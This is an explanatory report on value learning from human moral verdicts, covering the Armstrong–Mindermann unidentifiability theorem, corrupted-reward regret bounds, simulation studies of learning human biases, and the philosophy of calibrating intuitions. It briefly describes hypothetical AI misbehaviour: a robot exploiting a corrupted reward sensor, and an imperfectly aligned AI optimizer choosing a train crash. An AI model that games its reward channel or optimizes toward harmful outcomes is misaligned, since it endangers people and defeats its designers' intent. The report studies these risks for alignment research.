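Behavior doesn't completely determine a reward function, even when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that when people choose well but with some randomness, their behavior determines their rewards only up to an added constant that can differ between situations. This is harmless for verdicts, because adding the same number to "wrong" and "not wrong" on a case doesn't change which is higher.

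Economists have a more serious version of this view. Behavior depends on what people want, what they believe will happen and how much they care about the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one can't infer all three from behavior without further restrictions, a result with proofs going back to 1993. One common restriction is to assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Another is to treat the reward as known, for example by assuming that a player wants to win the game, and infer the beliefs instead.

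Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is worse because watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily reduce it, and because the candidates it leaves open include exact opposites.

### The cost of choosing the wrong explanation

A learner that can't identify the right values might still find a policy that does fairly well under every candidate set of values. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already proved a limit on this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied an AI agent that sees a reward for each state of the world, which some unknown process may have corrupted. Their example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot can't rule out that showers are as good as they seem and that the sensor fails when the robot bakes cakes instead.

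Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy would. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a second one, in which the true reward r in every state becomes 1 − r and the corruption undoes this flip before doing what the original corruption did. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to a constant, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other.

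In the moral setting, suppose a learner has to decide 100 cases and scores a point for each decision that the labeler's values support. By Theorem 1, the opposite values fit the labeler's verdicts too. A learner that would score 80 under one set of values would score 20 under the opposite set. So it can't guarantee a score above 50, and flipping a coin would average 50 under either set.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, take Armstrong and Mindermann's result as established and examine how much harm an imperfect copy of human values can do. In one of their models, an error about a single outcome is enough to cause a train crash. An AI controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. The AI rates the other three settings as the humans do but rates the crash highest, so if it is a powerful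 optimizer, it will choose the crash. They show that such a copy can exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

### Five explanations of the same two verdicts

Results like Theorem 1 usually stop being an obstacle once the learner prefers simple explanations. Infinitely many rules fit the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, but the simplest one gives 10 as the next number. One might expect the same preference, known as Occam's razor, to rule out planners that ignore a person's values.

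Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behavior and need little beyond the behavior itself:

1. The reward is 1 for doing what the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In verdict data, these are labelers whose values are exactly what they said.
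2. The reward is always zero, and the planner produces the observed behavior whatever the reward. These are labelers with no values, who answer by fixed habit.
3. Both parts of the first pair have their signs reversed, so the person always picks what they value least. These labelers always say the opposite of what they value.

They also show how to make a mirror image of any pair, including the one that people would consider reasonable. Define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. The person in the mirror image has the opposite values and all the usual human biases, plus one that reverses the values before the others apply.

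Suppose that Dana's considered values condemn both hosts, and that she excuses the silent one because of omission bias. Her two verdicts then have at least these five explanations:

| Explanation | Values on the act | Values on the omission | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pair (by supposition) | Wrong | Wrong | Reports values, but excuses omissions |
| Values are the verdicts | Wrong | Not wrong | Reports values |
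| No values | None | None | Condemns the act and excuses the omission by habit |
| Always says the opposite | Not wrong | Wrong | Reports the reverse of values |
| Mirror image of the reasonable pair | Not wrong | Not wrong | Reverses values, then excuses omissions |

The table lists every possible combination of values on the two cases. The label-swapping problem in the Dawid-Skene model is a small example of the same mirror symmetry.

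Opposite values can also explain the same behavior in more ordinary cases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob, who has been betting as if his is stronger. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and both explain the call.

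### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove about simplicity

Proposition 7 shows that the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs compatible with the behavior. Running any compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy π. A short extra program can then convert π into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by attaching a reward of zero. If these conversions each add at most *c* bits, every degenerate pair is at most *c* bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. For example, if the simplest compatible pair took a million bits and *c* were 200, no degenerate pair would take more than 1,000,200 bits.

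Proposition 8 shows that a pair and its mirror image are about equally simple. Reversing both signs adds at most *c* bits, and reversing them again restores the original, so neither can be more than *c* bits longer than the other.

Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Checking every possible action against the person's behavior is slow, so a measure could count running time as well as program length. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs would still be near the minimum, provided that planners can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring only the values to be simple favors the labeler with no values, and requiring only the planner to be simple favors the labeler whose values are the verdicts. Requiring the values and the planner to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it allows a new degenerate pair that uses one of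 them for some situations and another for the rest.

The nearest equivalent of Occam's razor in machine learning is regularization, which penalizes complicated models during training. Armstrong later presented the argument in an online essay. In his introduction to the essay, Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, but he thought it suggested that regularization would fail too.

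### What they only argue

The propositions show that some bad explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the reasonable explanation is more complicated than these, but this is only a conjecture (Conjecture 9), which they support with three informal arguments.

A reasonable pair of values and biases has to contain a great deal of detail about the biases. In experiments on anchoring, people asked to think about the last digits of their social security number offered more or less for goods depending on those digits. A full account would have to give the size of the effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, since the person they describe either makes no mistakes or makes the same one every time.

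They also argue that this detail goes beyond what the behavior contains. People disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and a person may change their mind after hearing an argument or answering questions in a different order. Choosing one decomposition means settling all these disagreements, which takes extra information. Finally, they argue that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple way to get from behavior to values for a very long time without finding one. They call this failure indicative but not a proof.

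These arguments leave open the possibility that the shortest program for Dana's behavior computes her considered values and then applies her biases to them. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, however complicated it was. Proposition 7 would still hold, but the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, since they have to build on that program. In the standard version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so a pair that is only 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

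Similar constructions are possible in physics, but few people conclude from them that simplicity is useless. The history of the universe fits the theory that its initial conditions contain a list of everything that will ever happen, and that the laws of nature only reproduce the list. This theory is nearly as short as any other, because a program for the true laws can generate the list. Defenders of Conjecture 9 can answer that physicists mostly want predictions, and that any theory that generates the right history provides them. But physicists also want to know what would have happened under different conditions, which requires the right division between laws and initial conditions.

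Armstrong and Mindermann therefore haven't ruled out that a learner using Occam's razor could find a person's values. Dana's verdicts suggest why one shouldn't rely on this. "Condemn harmful acts" is a shorter description of them than "condemn all harm, then excuse omissions." When a bias is regular enough to state in a few words, a learner that prefers short explanations will tend to count it as a value.

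### The charge that the theorem is trivial

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof of Theorem 1 trivial, and Everitt and colleagues say that their own result isn't surprising. If any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. A referee in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018) argued that the regret bound added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and thought the important contribution was the argument about simplicity.

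Theorem 1 shows that any method that infers values from verdicts must restrict the planners, even if its designers never wrote the restriction down. Taking verdicts at face value is one such restriction. The theorem doesn't seem to show that inferring values is hopeless, because nobody thinks that every planner is equally plausible.

### The undefined "reasonable" language

Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the reasonable pair is written as the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. Both their propositions would be useless in that language because *c* would be huge. They exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable if *c* is intuitively low, and they acknowledge that nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable.

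The NeurIPS referee made a related complaint that the constant in the draft's theorems could be large and that the paper gave no upper limit on it. The referee also wanted a better defense of the assumption that biases take extra information to describe, and raised the paper's score after finding the reply convincing.

The worry is not very serious for ordinary programming languages, in which reversing a sign or picking the largest number from a list takes a line or two of code. Designing a language around the reasonable pair would also require knowing that pair in advance, so the language would contain the normative assumption.

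A pair and its mirror image, though, may differ in length by only a few bits. If "pursues R" is slightly shorter to write than "avoids R" in the chosen language, the learner will favor one pair over the other, by a factor of about a thousand if the difference is ten bits. More data will not change that factor, so the learner's conclusion about whether Dana condemns poisoning would depend on a detail of notation.

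### People read one another's values successfully

Everyone infers other people's values from their behavior, and those people often agree that the inference was right. The objection is that this should be impossible if the theorem is correct.

In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong replied that humans share the assumptions they need. Evolution has given people similar mental machinery for working out what others want, and they apply much the same machinery to themselves. Two observers of Dana will therefore tend to agree with each other and with her about what she wants. Each observer infers her values from both her behavior and a built-in prior over planners.

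Armstrong applied this point to programmers building a clickbait detector, who collect headlines that people click on but don't really want to read. Choosing these headlines requires the programmers' own judgment of what readers want, though it may feel to them like ordinary debugging. Relying on that judgment works while people agree and situations are familiar. It is less reliable across cultures, and Armstrong expected it to fail in the unfamiliar situations that a powerful AI could create.

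This reply explains the success, but the success is still relevant. If people's shared assumptions are good, a learner could borrow them. But those assumptions help less with a bias that everyone has. If nearly everyone feels that staying silent is more excusable than handing over the glass, observers who think the same way will find Dana's verdict natural and see no mistake in it.

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that changing a few words turns the proof that humans have no identifiable values into a proof that computers have no identifiable files. Nothing in the physics of a computer marks a pattern of charges as a file, but people still find files by making a loose assumption, such as that files are whatever appears in the file viewer. The commenter suggested an equally loose assumption for values, that what a person does serves their values better than most of the other things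 they could have done.

### Verdicts as statements of value

Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind behavior like buying, driving and playing poker, which is only indirect evidence of what a person values. But when Dana gives a moral verdict by marking an act "wrong," she is stating what she thinks about right and wrong, so it may seem that the learner doesn't have to infer anything.

The mathematical result also applies to statements. A complete policy includes everything the person would say in every situation, and a planner can turn values into false statements as easily as into bad purchases. But one can reasonably assume that people usually mean what they say, and this assumption helps more in interpreting verdicts than it would in interpreting poker play. It makes it very unlikely that a labeler always says the opposite of what they think, and it makes the mirror image of the reasonable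 pair of planner and values very unlikely too.

It is less effective against labelers who answer by habit. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined the human ratings that companies use to train AI systems. They argue that many of these ratings don't express a preference at all, because people will answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot. In their data, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's view of whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

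Assuming that Dana is sincere also doesn't help the learner make the most important choice here, between the reasonable pair and the pair in which her values are exactly her verdicts. The assumption excludes lying and answering by habit, but it fits both pairs, because someone can sincerely state a verdict that they would withdraw on reflection. A stronger assumption, that her verdicts are correct, would rule out any bias from the start.

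The learner could also ask Dana whether she is too easy on omissions. Her answer would be useful if she knows her own biases, but that is a further assumption about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases and that their judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions.

### Looking inside and intervening

If behavior isn't enough, perhaps the learner could examine the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine reading the program that Alice runs when she plays poker. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if that chance is below one half. The code would show whether she wants money or wants Bob, but only to someone who knows what each variable stands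 for, and the variables in a brain aren't labeled.

Armstrong's essay gives an example in which even an agent's full program does not determine what it values. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the switch is pressed again. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the switch forces it to press the second, or it wants to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or the switch changes what it wants.

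Philosophers worked on the same problem in the 1970s, which they called radical interpretation, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. Donald Davidson tried to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behavior, while David Lewis started from all the physical facts about the person. Both relied on a principle of charity, under which the interpreter prefers readings that make the person mostly reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that principle a normative assumption.

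Experiments can help when the learner already has a short list of possible planners. Biechy and colleagues proved that watching can't reveal a fixed bias in how a user perceives results, but they also studied an observer who can make an option fail. After enough forced failures, an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test can't detect a user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, because that user sees forced failures just as an unbiased user does. Such tests would add no information for Armstrong and Mindermann's learner, which already has the person's response to every one of them. The test is informative in Biechy and colleagues' setting because they consider only two kinds of user.

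### How much an assumption has to rule out

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and values will let a learner infer the rest from data. Other researchers have since tested assumptions of this kind.

Commenters on Armstrong's essay debated at length how much the learner must assume. One described someone picking up a knife and making a sandwich. The person could have stabbed themselves with the knife but didn't, which is enough to rule out the idea that they always do the opposite of what they want, or that they want nothing. A few thousand examples like this, each labeled as something a person clearly did or didn't want to do, might eliminate most of the dangerous candidate explanations of human behavior.

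Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints eliminate the degenerate pairs, but he did not think the remaining pairs were all safe. Many of them are simpler than the reasonable pair, and excluding each one takes more information. He expected that by the time the learner had enough information, its designers would have written in most of the values by hand. The commenter replied that a reward function trained on a reasonably large set of examples should generalize to new ones, and asked why it wouldn't.

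## The view that modest assumptions about labelers are enough

Armstrong and the commenter agreed that a learner needs assumptions about how people err, and disagreed about how many. People who take the middle position side with the commenter. They accept that any values fit any verdicts if people can err in any way at all. But they think that a few weak premises rule out the absurd explanations, and that the verdicts can then do most of the remaining work. They usually combine some of these premises:

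1. Labelers are roughly competent, so their verdicts usually match their values.
2. Labelers err in the same way across similar cases.
3. The learner already knows the labelers' values in some cases.

Assuming that Dana is competent rules out only one of the four possible lists of her values. With no premises, 64 planners fit her verdicts on the two hosts under each list. Competence means that, whatever her values are, at least one of her two verdicts matches them. No competent planner fits the list that excuses the act and condemns the omission, while 27 fit each of the others. If all competent planners and all four lists were equally likely at the start, the learner would now give a one-third chance each to her values condemning both hosts, only the active one, or neither. The act and omission rates of 70% and 40% already allowed these same three explanations.

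The learner can use the other two premises to choose among them. Suppose the learner knows from another source that 90% of labelers would, on reflection, condemn a man who silently watches a stranger drink from a poisoned bottle, but only 60% of the recorded verdicts condemn him. If bias also lowers the condemnation rate for the silent host by 30 percentage points, the rate implied by the labelers' values is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, the same as the rate for the act.

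However, erring "in the same way" can mean more than one thing. Perhaps a third of the people whose values condemn an omission excuse it anyway. That would also turn 90% into 60%, but the share whose values condemn the silent host would then be 0.40 / (2/3) = 0.60, which leaves a real gap of 10 points between act and omission. The verdicts on these omissions fit both versions of the error.

### A test with simulated people

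*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) is the main test of these premises. It examined whether a learner could work out people's goals and their biases together. In one example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that treats all mistakes as random can't tell which explanation is right.

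The researchers used simulated people, whose goals they could set. Each simulated person moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Of the twelve kinds of simulated person, one planned perfectly, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two were tempted by nearby rewards in different ways. The other six were noisy versions of these.

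The learner saw 8,000 demonstrations from one kind of person and had to infer the rewards. Its score was the reward a perfect planner would collect using the rewards the learner inferred, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The researchers averaged the scores over ten runs with different random seeds.

They built each premise into the program. They modeled people as erring in the same way everywhere by using a single neural network as the planner for every grid. To model people as roughly competent, they first trained that network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together until they fit the behavior. For the premise that some values are known, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. It learned the planner from those and used it to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000.

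| What the learner assumed | Average reward recovered |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People plan well, apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| One planner for all grids, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| One planner for all grids, starting near perfect | 86.4% |
| One planner for all grids, and nothing more | 2.6% |

The weak assumptions did better than either fixed assumption about how people plan, but only when the learner could assume more than that a single planner was used for all grids. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah explained that rewards and penalties in the grids were fairly symmetric, so relying on randomly chosen rewards would earn about zero on average. The learner that scored 2.6% had therefore learned almost nothing about the rewards.

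Much of the advantage came from not having to guess which fixed assumption was right. Assuming perfect planning recovered 87.3% of the reward from people who did plan perfectly, but 8.5% when the same people were noisy. The learned planners' results were usually close to those of whichever fixed assumption suited the person better.

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed, because neural networks were poor planners. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning formula recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered 86.9%. The researchers judged this loss to be much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. The loss reflects the networks of 2019, and they expected better networks to reduce it.

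A more lasting difficulty is defining what it means for someone to plan in the same way everywhere. Shah told Filan that he could not write down a formal definition, because a single planner could contain a separate rule for every grid. In practice, the experiment relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions. The middle position therefore still needs a preference for simplicity, alongside other premises. Shah and colleagues also call the premise of uniform planning strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. A labeler's errors about promises may therefore reveal little about her errors about omissions.

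### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

Shah and colleagues also measured how often each learner predicted a person's next move in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the results for people who planned perfectly:

| Planner | Reward recovered | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
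| Network starting near perfect | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The learner that recovered almost none of the reward predicted behavior best for all twelve kinds of person. Several moves are often equally good, so even a learner with the correct rewards may not predict which one a person will make. A network that is free to fit the behavior in any way can probably learn a person's habits in choosing among those moves without getting the rewards right.

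Developers often judge a moral model by how well it predicts unseen verdicts. In this experiment, that test was a poor way to rank the learners, even though it used new situations. Choosing the model that predicts verdicts best could mean choosing the one with the worst account of people's values.

Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how this happens. Someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model in which the person is working toward the goal could predict all of them, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal could push its accuracy below 99%.

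The same thing can happen with verdicts. Suppose that labelers judging by their values alone would condemn the silent host 70% of the time, and that omission bias lowers this rate by 30 points. A model that has the values right but estimates the bias at 25 points predicts a rate of 45%. A model that assumes the verdicts are unbiased predicts 40%, which matches the data, so it scores better on the test even though its estimate of the labelers' values is off by 30 points.

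Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect a model with the right values to predict finer details better, but they point out that similar expectations have failed before. For example, linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet the language models that predicted text best treated it as a sequence of words. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to what the person values.

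### Bounding the bias

A learner may only need to assume that a bias is no larger than some limit, rather than know its size. The data then narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value, which is called partial identification.

If bias shifts the recorded rate p by at most B in either direction, then v, the rate implied by the labelers' values, lies between p − B and p + B. For the recorded rates of 0.70 and 0.40, this gives:

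| Largest bias allowed | v for the act | v for the omission | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.20 to 0.60 | −0.10 to 0.70 |

With a limit of 0.10, the two ranges don't overlap, so the labelers value the act and the omission differently, and at least 10 of the 30 points are not bias. With a limit of 0.20, the ranges overlap between 0.50 and 0.60, so the labelers might value the two equally, or even condemn the omission more. Equal values become possible once the limit reaches 0.15, half the recorded gap.

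Other questions have different thresholds. If the policy is to prohibit whatever the values of more than half the labelers condemn, the learner can be sure that the act is prohibited when the limit is below 0.20, and that the omission is permitted when the limit is 0.10 or less. With a limit of 0.12, the learner would know that the act is prohibited and that labelers value the two cases differently, but not whether the omission should be prohibited too.

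A further weak assumption can narrow the ranges, which collecting more verdicts would not do. Suppose labelers are never too harsh about one host while being too lenient about the other. The biases in the two rates can then differ by at most B. With a limit of 0.20, the gap lies between 0.10 and 0.50, so the true rates differ.

The limit needs a justification, and labelers' general competence isn't enough. If omissions make up 5% of a dataset, labelers could be right about 95% of all cases and still be wrong about every omission. A useful limit has to hold for omissions in particular, and anyone who suspects a strong omission bias will reject such a limit.

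Competence can also fail permanently for some people. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a user with strong confirmation bias has some chance of choosing an inferior option forever. If this happens, a learner that assumes the user is close to optimal will conclude that the user prefers that option, and will become more confident the longer it watches.

### What a correct model determines

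Even knowing exactly how people err may not be enough to recover their values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines this problem in detail. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's goals from their behavior, and the paper's "behavioral model" is roughly what this report calls a "planner".

Whether a behavioral model determines someone's values depends on how precisely the learner needs to know them. The model is good enough if any two sets of values that produce the same behavior are equivalent for the learner's purpose. For some purposes, it might be enough that the same course of action is best under both sets. A stricter standard is that both sets rank every possible course of action in the same order.

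Suppose the learner knows that Dana excuses every omission, whatever her values are. It then has her planner exactly right, but it can't learn from her verdicts whether her values condemn omissions, because she would give the same verdicts either way. If she excused only half of the omissions that her values condemn, the learner could find out by showing her many similar cases. She would condemn about half of them if her values condemned such omissions, and none if they didn't.

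Some well-documented human biases cause this problem. Many psychologists think that people discount the future hyperbolically, giving a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* measures impatience. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that a learner that knows how such people discount still generally can't infer even the best course of action for them from their behavior.

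For such people, it can also be unclear what "best" means. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the eventual benefit is worth 30. With *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person joins. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Deciding whether this person values exercise requires deciding which calculation reflects their values.

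### How wrong the model can be

No one has a perfect account of how people err, so the learner's model *f* will differ from the person's real planner *g*. If the person's values are R, the learner sees the behavior g(R) and looks for values that would produce the same behavior under *f*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call *f* robust to this mistake if the values the learner finds are always within a chosen distance of the true ones. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 when two sets of values rank all courses of action in the same order. They add three technical conditions, mainly to exclude unusual cases.

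Some mistaken assumptions about people do a learner little harm. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers the standard model, in which people choose at random but favor better actions. A learner using this model will still rank courses of action correctly if it is wrong only about the amount of randomness. It will find the best actions even if the person follows some other rule, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. Similarly, misjudging how careless labelers are does little harm if they are more likely than not to give the correct verdict on every case. That condition fails when a bias is strong enough to make the wrong verdict more likely.

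Other mistakes are serious however small they are. Suppose a person weights each future step at 0.99 times the one before, while the learner assumes 0.98. The person would behave the same if their values also included a reward of 990 at one step and an unavoidable penalty of 1,000 at the next, because 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. At the learner's rate, that combination is worth 990 − 980 = 10, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. The learner sees the same behavior either way and draws the same conclusion, so in one of the two cases that conclusion must be badly wrong when measured at the learner's rate.

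Skalse and Abate prove that any error about the discount rate or about how actions lead to outcomes can cause a wide class of models to infer values almost unrelated to the true ones (a distance of about 0.5). The theorems concern sequences of actions, and a single verdict involves no discounting. But verdicts do depend on labelers' beliefs about outcomes, such as whether the guest would have listened to a warning, so a learner that misjudges those beliefs could still misread the labelers' values.

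Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model is robust to arbitrarily small changes in behavior. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof relies on people with opposite but extremely weak preferences, who behave almost identically. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such people may be rare and suggest excluding them.

These worst-case results show that a nearly correct model can lead to very wrong values, but not that it usually will. Under the middle position, there is therefore no general guarantee that a roughly correct account of labelers' errors leads to roughly correct values.

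### When errors are informative

Simulations are more encouraging. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that modeled a simulated person's bias correctly with learners that modeled it incorrectly. A learner that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the person's behavior and kept its initial guess about what the person wanted. But a learner that assumed the right type of bias and the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noise.

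Steinhardt and Evans found something similar for procrastination. A simulated person, Alice, has nine days to complete a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed Alice was rational apart from noise was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A learner that also treated hyperbolic discounting as possible, but not certain, never became confident of this.

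Chan and colleagues found that biased behavior can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behavior, if the learner models the bias correctly. In their driving simulation, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars however much they value speed. A short-sighted driver merges if speed matters little to them, and swings off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. With four possible sets of preferences, the short-sighted driver's behavior supplied about half the information needed to tell them apart, while the far-sighted driver's supplied almost none.

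The same could happen with verdicts. A labeler who never errs calls both a broken promise and an assault "wrong," so her verdicts don't show which she thinks is worse. If she sometimes excuses wrongs by mistake, and more often when she thinks they are minor, her pattern of mistakes shows how she ranks them. Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which perfectly rational choices carry no information about a person's values and noisy choices identify them completely. But an error helps only if it varies with the person's values. A habit of excusing every omission destroys information, as Dana's case shows.

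### Evidence from people

Shah and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both used simulated people, because it is hard to score a learner on real ones. Chan and colleagues explain that an experimenter could ask subjects to report their values and check whether the learner recovers them. But the experimenter would have to assume something about the biases in those reports, and might never discover that the assumption was wrong.

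Godara (2025, *Bias or Optimality?*) found a way to test a method for detecting bias without knowing anyone's true values. The method comes from experiments where people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown chances of paying off, then see what both would have paid. Psychologists fit a model in which people revise their estimates by a fixed fraction of the difference between the outcome and what they expected, with separate fractions for good and bad news. People seem to learn more from good news about the option they chose and from bad news about the one they rejected, which looks like confirmation bias.

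Godara fitted the same model to simulated agents that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule and had no bias. The fit showed the same bias in them. An unbiased Bayesian learner moves its estimate a third of the way toward the first outcome but only a twelfth of the way toward the tenth, because each new outcome adds less to what it already knows. It therefore switches between options less often. In the standard model the fraction can't shrink, so the reduced switching appears as bias.

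This shows that a modest-looking assumption, such as a constant rate of learning, can make people appear biased. They may still be biased, and Godara proposes further experiments to separate the two explanations. A researcher who measured omission bias as the gap between 70% and 40% could likewise find a bias in labelers who made no mistakes.

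## The view that moral judgment has no independent standard to correct it against

Godara simulated agents that were unbiased by design, and so could show that a standard test finds bias even when there is none. Nobody can build a human labeler that way, so checking a test of moral bias requires another source of correct answers. Some philosophers think no useful source exists. If they are right, better data and better models of human error won't be enough, because a learner would have no standard to correct the verdicts against.

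### Cummins's dilemma

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, begins by comparing philosophy to science. A scientist builds a theory to fit a set of observations and may dismiss an observation that doesn't fit as noise. A philosopher does the same with intuitions, which are judgments about cases that seem right without an argument. Most moral verdicts in a dataset are probably intuitions in this sense.

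Scientists can check their instruments. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins thought the proper response was to calibrate the telescope by pointing it at something whose size, shape and color people already knew and seeing what distortions it introduced.

In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe sets out Cummins's requirements for a standard for checking intuitions. The standard must give access to the facts in question. It can't come from intuition, or from anything else that still needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts. It also can't consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, because then there is no point in checking. Cummins thought that only a fully worked-out theory of the subject, accepted for virtues such as simplicity, could meet these conditions.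 He concluded that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed," because anyone who had such a theory could use it to answer every question directly.

Calibrating moral verdicts would mean measuring the bias b(x) on cases where the learner already knows v(x), the rate at which labelers would condemn the case if they made no errors. This requires independent access to the moral facts. A developer with complete access to those facts could train an AI system on them directly and would not need to collect verdicts.

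Cummins also suspected that intuitions come from unspoken theories that are probably inaccurate. This stronger claim needs its own evidence, because an uncalibrated instrument may still be accurate.

### Whether eyesight would pass

Cummins's conditions may be too strict for any source of knowledge. An ophthalmologist tests a patient's eyesight by comparing what the patient reads with what is on the chart. The ophthalmologist knows what is on the chart by looking at it, so the test itself depends on eyesight. Irikefe argues that nobody could calibrate human vision under Cummins's conditions, and that checking sight against touch or hearing wouldn't help, because those senses would need calibrating too. The entry on intuition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about evidence in general, since requiring every source to be certified by another leads to an infinite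 regress.

This is a good reply to the charge that uncalibrated judgment is worthless, but it doesn't help anyone find a particular error. Someone who misjudges distances will trip on the stairs, but someone who is too lenient about omissions may never face a consequence that reveals the mistake. The philosopher Avner Baz, whom Irikefe quotes, says the worst that can happen to a person judging a thought experiment is "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus."

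Irikefe answers that contact with reality doesn't reliably correct people either. In a survey of almost 700 American adults, researchers showed a photograph of Donald Trump's half-empty inauguration and one of Barack Obama's crowded inauguration. Among Trump voters, 15% said the half-empty one showed more people, compared with 3% of non-voters. But the researchers could identify and measure this bias, even if the voters would never admit to it, because the photographs showed which crowd was larger. A learner that studies only moral verdicts has no comparable evidence to check them against.

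### Starting from the easy cases

Galileo didn't have a complete theory of the moon, but he and his contemporaries could test the telescope on towers and other objects on earth. They had to assume that it would work the same way on the sky, and Galileo's opponent Martin Horky attacked that assumption. Even so, their tests show that calibration can begin with partial knowledge, a possibility that Cummins's dilemma leaves out.

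Jonathan Weinberg and four colleagues explored this option in *Intuition & Calibration* (2012). They proposed combining a set of cases whose answers are secure with a theory of how the instrument works that would justify extending the results to other cases. They concluded that philosophers don't yet have both for any kind of intuition. Everyday judgments might provide secure answers, but no theory connects them to most of the cases philosophers discuss. Expert judgments and those people feel most strongly come with a theory that would extend to these cases, but they are not secure enough to start from.

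Irikefe thinks the missing theory exists. People judge invented cases with the same skills they use on real ones, so their reliability about everyday kindness and cruelty should carry over to any case that could easily happen in the actual world. Even a rare event can meet this standard. Winning a lottery does, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. The case of the two hosts and their juice would also qualify, but a story about people who split in two would not.

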